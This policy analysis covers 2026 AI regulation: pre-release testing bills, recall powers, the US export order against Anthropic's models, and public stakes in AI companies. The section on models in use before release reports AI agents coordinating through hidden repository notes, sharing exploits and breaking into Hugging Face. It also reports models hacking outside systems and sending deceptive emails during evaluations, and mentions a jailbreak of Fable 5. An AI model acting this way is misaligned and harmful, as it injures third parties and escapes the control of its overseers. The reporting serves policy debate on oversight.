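Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a fairly mild bill on pre-release checks in July. His Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer guidance that the developer could ignore. The bill doesn't require developers to wait for the tests to finish before releasing the model, and it has no procedure for disputes about the results, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

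The penalty for refusing access starts at $100,000 a day, which is small for a frontier developer. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, less than one week of delay costs the developer in the worked example. The minimum fine alone would therefore not make waiting worthwhile, though courts could set a higher figure and a company might comply to protect its reputation.

Warner's later bill would create an AI Safety Board and provides for access to models 45 days before release. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked the bill in the Senate and that Warner had promised to keep pushing for it. Senate negotiators have meanwhile discussed a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let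 the federal government block models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

Amodei's June proposal would also let the government block releases, but only for dangers in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not specify them.

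A computing threshold is cruder than the NSA's classified one but easier to follow, because a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross it. California, New York and Illinois already define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and European law applies extra duties above 10²⁵, according to Latham & Watkins. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so such a threshold will catch some harmless models and may miss an efficiently trained one with serious cyber skills.

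Anthropic's own draft legislation was more cautious than its chief executive's essay. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The court requirement protects a developer from an official with a grudge, which Anthropic had reason to care about. But "imminent" is an odd test for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet, because test results might show that it could help someone build a weapon without showing that anyone is about to try.

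China has had a compulsory check since 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the regulator if they offer the Chinese public a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the filing works much like an approval. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public in August 2023 only after the authorities had cleared it. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 questions, which the provider draws from a test bank. The risks it lists are mostly political content, discrimination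 and violations of other people's rights, so a pass is little evidence of whether a model can hack into a power station.

| Design | Who tests | Clock | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 and its framework | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Classified threshold for coverage; no published pass mark | None under the order |
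| Warner's July bill | NSA | At least 21 days before release (45 in his later bill) | None to pass; the NSA gives guidance | No procedure for disputed results |
| Amodei's June proposal | A government agency or authorised private testers | The essay sets no period | No unacceptable risk in four areas | Safeguards against favouritism, not specified |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a licence | As long as a court takes, if the government seeks a block | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court decides before any block |
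| China's filing rules | The provider, then the regulator | Before the service opens to the public | Partly published, mostly about content | No special procedure in the measures |

### Models in use before release

A check at release comes too late to cover the period when a developer's staff are already using a new model, sometimes to design its successor. A compulsory wait could lengthen that period, because a company that can't yet sell a finished model has a strong incentive to use it internally.

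The most serious objection to checks at release is that a model can do harm before it is released, and the events of summer 2026 strengthened this objection. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an unreleased model was among those involved. OpenAI's researchers later traced the trouble back to early May, according to Nolan. Agents that were evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their security tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a sort of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A check at release would have come too late to prevent any of this.

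Testing can itself be dangerous. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, after a contractor's mistake had given it internet access. Nolan also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. That model's actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. A law that requires more testing therefore also needs rules on how testers contain the models.

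In the worked example, a 30-day check reduces expected harm by about $1.3 billion and costs the developer $214 million in delay. The check would still be worth having if four-fifths of that harm arose inside the company, where the check could not reach it. This assumes that the wait doesn't add to the danger inside the company, which critics doubt. The objection that release checks miss internal harm is therefore a better reason to add other safeguards than to have no checks.

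The August framework partly addresses internal use. Mitchell reports that employees would have only limited access to a model during the 30-day review. But the review comes close to launch, so most internal use would already have happened. The restriction also gives developers less reason to volunteer, since they would lose a month of their own work with the model as well as a month of sales. China's measures do not cover internal use, because they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

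Toner proposes quarterly assessments, which would separate testing from the launch date. Besides the danger inside companies, her reason is that developers are in a hurry to launch. Anything that has to happen before a release "will be under a lot of pressure to happen quickly", she told Axios, and could easily end up rushed. With quarterly assessments, no launch would be waiting on the result. She would combine them with outside audits and legal liability, and would make companies responsible for showing that they are not taking unreasonable risks.

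Quarterly assessments also leave a gap, because a developer could train and release a model between two visits. A model finished at a random point in the quarter would wait six and a half weeks on average for its first assessment. The visits also achieve little unless somebody can act on a bad result, for instance by restricting what staff may do with the model. The two approaches can be combined fairly easily, with regular visits to assess the models in a company's data centres and a shorter check before it releases one. The coalition that wrote to the Senate similarly asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

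In his November essay, Amodei goes further than quarterly visits and proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like that of its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. He would also limit how fast AI can improve itself by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Unlike the 30 days in the executive order, this waiting period applies to use inside the company, so it directly addresses the objection. It would also cost developers more than a late launch, because each wait could delay every later model. Somebody would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a great deal of money would depend on that decision.

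### Gaming the tests and finding the testers

Any test that decides whether a company may sell its product gives the company a reason to train for the test. Amodei describes a related problem from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can change its own policy when this happens, but Congress can take years to change a law.

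The best argument for the classified process in the June order is that secret tests are harder to train for. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the dangerous test material classified but publish a measure of computing power or capability that developers can use to work out whether they face a review. This seems sensible, because developers who expect a review can prepare a safer model but can't train it merely to answer the test questions well. Secrecy helps less when a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Embedded evaluators might do better there, because they could also see how the model behaves in ordinary work.

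The shortage of government testers is harder to overcome. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI in which the agency could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If lawmakers made testing compulsory without funding enough testers, developers could release models before testing was finished. Removing the deadline would prevent this but delay safe models.

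Licensed private testers could supply some of the staff needed to check models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a bipartisan House draft would have "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI audit frontier developers. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of $1 million. Amodei's proposal also allows for this arrangement. Private firms can usually pay more than the government for people who understand these models, and several firms could work at once when many models launch close together. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, and CAISI would still need enough skilled staff to notice when they are.

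## The case for withdrawing models after release, and the order of June 2026

Licensed testers, however many there are, will put a model through far fewer tasks than its customers do. If a flaw shows up once in every million requests, testers who send 100,000 requests have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers send 100 million requests a day, it will appear about 100 times on the first day, although somebody still has to notice and report it. The main argument for recall is that officials can act on this larger body of evidence, which comes from people using the model in ways that no tester thought of. Before the launch of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic says that its own staff, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported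 a way round them.

A recall power also lets developers release sound models without a compulsory wait. In the worked example, nine models in ten have no serious flaw even without extra testing, but a 30-day check costs the developer of each one $214 million. With a recall power, the developer decides how long to test, and officials need to look closely only at models that show signs of a problem, which suits an agency as short of staff as CAISI.

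The threat of recall also gives developers a reason to look for flaws that no official has thought of, because a company can lose a product over any serious flaw that is discovered, whether or not the regulator's pre-release tests cover it. This partly answers Amodei's complaint that fixed lists of requirements miss some of the biggest risks.

A developer can quickly switch a hosted model back on, so a mistaken recall does limited damage if officials correct it soon. Recalls are most useful against flaws that cause harm gradually or repeatedly.

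### Recall powers in European and American law

The European Union has the most explicit recall power over AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, a category that includes all frontier models, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also disables it for those who already have it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can legally bind the provider to any safety commitments it offers. The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can request extra safeguards, but requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate".

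A provider that ignores a request faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so its maximum fine at that rate would be about $2 billion.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. The EU amended the Act shortly beforehand through the AI Omnibus, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It did not change the August start of enforcement for general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement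 Phase Begins*, 2026), and it expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

The AI Emergency Button Act, one of two quite different US proposals known as the "kill switch bill", would require any advanced model sold in the country to have a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use it, so the bill would make a recall technically possible without letting the government order one. Its sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance it on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that the requirement would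 spread to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". The bill would probably change little for hosted frontier models, because Anthropic switched off two of them in under five hours in June without any such law.

The House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the government a recall power by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have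 taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A covered incident is one in which the system resisted a lawful shutdown, hid its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, pursued goals its developer did not intend, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is $140 million a week, which a developer with weekly revenue of $1.3 billion might be willing to pay to keep its best product on sale. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

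The bill fits neither of the best-known incidents of summer 2026 well. Amazon's June report described a weakness in Fable 5 that nobody has publicly linked to actual harm. OpenAI's agents did escape control when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but they were taking part in an evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the controlled environment. Even then, the bill might not cover a model that OpenAI had not yet offered to anyone.

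### The law behind the June order

The US government used export controls in June by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

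The letter relied on a statute about emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas its earlier rules had dealt with weights. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led companies to believe that remote use of software was not one. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Interviewed for *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the letter's legal ground "very shaky". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued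 to overturn the order, but the government lifted it before the end of the month.

Export law is poorly suited to recalls because it controls what foreigners receive, so it can't keep a dangerous model away from an American criminal. The June order removed the models from the market only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer with reliable identity checks could have kept selling to Americans.

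### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

Anthropic and the Trump administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Relations improved in April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the restricted release of the first Mythos model. They worsened again after the government approved a list of 111 further organisations and Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was urging emergency export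 controls, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and on Thursday its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models.

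On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models down. The formal letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a general risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter gave no evidence that this was likely. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

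The two sides disagree about what happened on the calls that day. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the government's concerns. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

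A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call officials demanded the removal of Fable 5 without giving details. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the model's release. Both accounts may be partly true. If Anthropic spent the 90-minute deadline arguing that the flaw was minor, it had not refused to repair it, but officials could easily have taken the argument as a refusal.

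There is more public evidence on the technical question, and most of it favours Anthropic. However, nearly all the public test results come from Anthropic itself, whose product was recalled. The company later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could do everything described in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the recall and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Officials have published no test results that contradict this. Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. The two statements are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, and officials may have had classified reasons.

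Many cybersecurity specialists sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. They included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". This is a serious drawback in cybersecurity, because the skill that helps attackers find flaws to exploit also helps defenders find and patch them.

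Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained barred. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

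The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, among other things, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. In its own published list of promises, Anthropic offered government testers early access, quick warnings, a share of its computing power, new teams to work on the government's research priorities, and its reports on hostile users before publication. The exact terms of the agreement remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

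### Changes after the recall

The best-documented change is the stricter classifier in Fable 5, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it performed worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also launched a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks, and set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. These steps help expose flaws rather than conceal them, although Anthropic chose them while the government and the press were watching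 closely.

The recall's clearest possible effect on other developers is OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6. Kessler, the government official in charge of export controls, openly treats the recall as a reason for companies to accept pre-release checks. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the process in Trump's executive order.

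It is much harder to tell whether the prospect of recall makes developers test more before launch. Anthropic's heaviest documented effort came before the order, when it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It may have feared government action even then, since, according to Fox Business, officials had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order, but it may equally have been worried about attacks, lawsuits or its reputation. No developer has published figures for comparing testing time before and after June.

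The recall may also have cost Anthropic too little to change its behaviour much. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $3.3 billion in 18 days, and it lost only part of that because its other models stayed on sale. If a recall cost $3.3 billion instead of $6 billion, the developer in the worked example would test for about eight days instead of 2.8 weeks. This estimate leaves out lasting damage to customers' trust, but third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion does not suggest that customers left in large numbers.

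The June episode also gave developers reason to doubt that a safer model is less likely to be recalled. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government withdrew one model and left others with the same abilities on sale. Relations with officials seem to have mattered a good deal. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much to repair them, and the letter lifting the controls was addressed to him instead of Amodei. In September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic again: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." A competitor could decide to test more thoroughly or to stay on good terms with the Commerce Secretary, and the second option would probably cost less.

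The episode might also discourage people from reporting flaws. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched". If a report to the developer can lead the government to withdraw the product, investors, cloud partners and customers have a reason to keep quiet. Industries with a longer record of recalls, such as cars and medical devices, make it easier to study whether firms and their partners respond with care or with secrecy.

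### What a recall law has to settle

Members of Congress from both parties found the June procedure inadequate. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether it had tested all models against the same standard and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw. Five Democratic senators followed on 3 August with the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They accepted that the concerns might have been real but warned that developers and customers would plan around the uncertainty.

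| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Commission finds a recall "necessary and appropriate" | A covered incident, such as loss of control | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models |
| Evidence | The Commission can evaluate the model | The Secretary explains the decision to Congress | None published |
| Notice | A dialogue with the provider may come first | None required | About 90 minutes |
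| Appeal | EU courts | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeals court | No special procedure |
| Partial measures | Restricting availability | Limits on particular users or types of use | Exemptions for listed organisations |
| Dependent customers | No specific protection | The developer must notify them where practicable | No notice or protection |

A trigger based on actual harm, like the $100 million threshold in the House bill, protects developers from arbitrary orders but makes officials wait until the harm has occurred. Officials could act sooner if a newly found weakness were enough, but every frontier model has weaknesses, and Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to every developer would stop all new releases. A severity scale like the one Anthropic is drafting could help, because it would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do. On Anthropic's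 account, the June finding would score very low. Officials would need their own testers to check such scores, since developers have an interest in rating their flaws as minor.

How much notice is reasonable depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. If attackers are using a model to shut down power stations, even 90 minutes is too long. When nobody has reported any harm, giving the developer a day or two to examine the evidence adds little risk. It might also have prevented the argument over who refused what.

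Appeals also need to be fast, because the June restrictions lasted 18 days and an ordinary lawsuit can take far longer. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile. This protection is fairly weak because the same official decides both times, but it would at least force an early second look. The 30 June letter has no equivalent. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal if the government does so.

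Partial measures would often be enough. A developer can block one kind of request, suspend suspicious accounts or send risky questions to a weaker model, and the House bill lists several such steps. The June order was written as a partial restriction, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off access for everyone. Officials could avoid this if, before writing an order, they asked the developer what it can technically restrict.

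Customers had no say in June, although some had built the models into their work. Most could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which stayed available. The loss was worse for allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. A recall law could require developers to keep an earlier version ready for hospitals, utilities and similar users. This would cost money, but it would make officials less reluctant to recall a dangerous model.

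### Open-weight models

None of these designs works once a developer has published a model's weights. A government can order the main download sites and large cloud companies to remove the file, which would stop many law-abiding businesses from using the model, but not an attacker who already had a copy. Article 93 makes no exception for open-weight models, but it has the same limitation. The House bill applies to companies that provide a hosted service or something similar, so it does not cover a company that only publishes weights. American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can freely download, so the legal basis of the June order would have been even weaker for an open-weight model.

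A recall power therefore makes publishing weights somewhat more attractive. In the worked example, the threat of a $6 billion recall raises the developer's expected costs from $100 million to $339 million. A developer that publishes the weights and earns nothing from hosting avoids the extra $239 million. This would hardly tempt Anthropic, which earns billions of dollars a quarter from hosted sales, but it could influence a company that earns little from hosting and was already undecided about publishing. Recall is also supposed to encourage testing, and a developer that publishes its weights loses that incentive.

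A government that relies on recalls for hosted models could still test open ones before publication. It could also require developers to run an open model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights, so that officials could learn from real use while they could still act. The delay would burden universities and small companies that lack the servers to host a large model, and foreign developers might ignore the requirement. Officials also couldn't learn from hosted use what people will do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

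## The case for public shares in AI companies

Recalls and pre-release checks leave a frontier developer's profits, and most decisions about what it builds, with its private owners. Supporters of a public stake want the public to have a share of the profits, a say in the decisions, or both. Their argument for sharing profits is that AI could make a few companies enormously rich while reducing what many people earn from work, so the public should own part of those companies. Their argument for control is that shareholder votes and board seats would let people who answer to voters block harmful decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, makes both arguments, but the two goals require different kinds of shares.

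A government that only wants income from AI companies doesn't need voting rights. It should hold shares in many companies, since nobody knows which will succeed, and its stakes must be large to produce much income per person. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in March 2026, 5 per cent of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6. The Fulcrum estimates that 5 per cent stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would together be worth around $800 billion, which would raise the yearly payment to about $120.

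Control depends much more on the rights attached to the shares than on their value. A golden share with a veto over releases would let the public block a release but bring in almost no money. A shareholder with 5 per cent of the ordinary votes would be outvoted on most contested decisions. The aims of control and income can also conflict. A fund that owned half of the developer in the worked example would lose $25 million for every week that it delayed a release, and households that relied on its payments might object.

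Public shares could give the public income from AI, but so could taxes. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", so ownership should be broader. The federal corporate income tax, however, already resembles a non-voting stake, at 21 per cent of profits, and Congress could raise it. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Amodei has suggested funding long-term income support with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, although he also mentions "universal capital accounts". One advantage of shares over a profits tax is that they can gain value for years before a company makes any profit. But they can lose value just as fast, and Futurism objects that such a fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts.

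### OpenAI's fund and the 5 per cent stake

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" on 6 April 2026, in a paper that also covered safety-net programmes and the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth from AI. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

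A more concrete version emerged in early July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. The company would donate them to a fund loosely modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. OpenAI wants other developers to give similar stakes. The talks were "very preliminary", and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

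The Financial Times, as quoted in Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack*, said that OpenAI hoped to "clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial interest. When the story appeared, officials were still deciding when GPT-5.6 could go on general sale. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". If OpenAI only wanted to avoid delays like that of GPT-5.6, a $42.6 billion stake would be a very expensive way to do it. At the worked example's $50 million a week, that sum would pay for more than 16 years of delay. The offer makes more sense if OpenAI fears much heavier regulation, wants a government that would hesitate to let it fail, or sincerely wants to share the gains. The company may also never have expected anyone to accept.

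### Trump's June statements

Trump took up the idea before the OpenAI story broke. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public, which would become a partner in them. He said all the major companies would attend a White House meeting on the subject, but none was scheduled and some of the companies had not heard about it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Several of the newspaper's sources suspected the idea had come from Altman. On 10 June Trump said he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss "giving back something to the public", as Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) reported.

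Trump did not say in these remarks how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry voting rights. His advisers disagreed about who should hold them, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that the government helps to fund. Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The administration had dropped plans for a general sovereign wealth fund in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt.

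### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders released on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on every company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. Each company would pay by issuing new shares until the government held 50 per cent of every class, including special voting shares like the one that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

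The bill covers chips, data centres and advanced robotics as well as large models. Sanders' office estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI would together be worth only about $0.9 trillion at their spring 2026 valuations, so most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and the AI divisions of groups such as Google. Those groups would have 90 days to split their AI business from their other businesses.

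Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's approval, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would name as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. Company law normally obliges directors to serve the company and its shareholders, but these directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals above profit, and nobody could successfully sue them for it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that voting shares and "equal representation" on the boards would give the government power to block decisions that hurt citizens.

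The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which Sanders' office says could pay everyone more than $1,000. But the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, Roll Call reports. For Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, a 5 per cent dividend to all shareholders would cost about $48 billion a year, or 72 per cent of its annualised revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". Allowing the fund to sell some shares would solve this, but the fund would gradually give up its votes.

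None of the proposals had led to a transfer of shares by December 2026. The Sanders bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Roll Call wrote in June that it was unlikely to pass under Republican control.

| | OpenAI's 5% idea | Trump's "giving back" | Sanders bill | Intel deal, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% of each leading developer | Not stated | 50% of each company above $200 million in yearly AI sales | About 10% |
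| Votes | Not announced | Not announced | Full votes and board seats | Must usually follow the board |
| Holder | A public fund or household accounts | Trump Accounts or a sovereign wealth fund | A fund run by seven commissioners | Department of Commerce |
| New law | Probably | Probably, and certainly for a tax | Yes | None; used existing grant programmes |
| Position in December 2026 | No agreement | No agreement | Not passed | In force |

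Other developers have shown little enthusiasm. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in June that the company had not spent much time on the idea, according to *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026). Google did not immediately answer Reuters, and xAI declined to comment to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration, according to a source in Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*.

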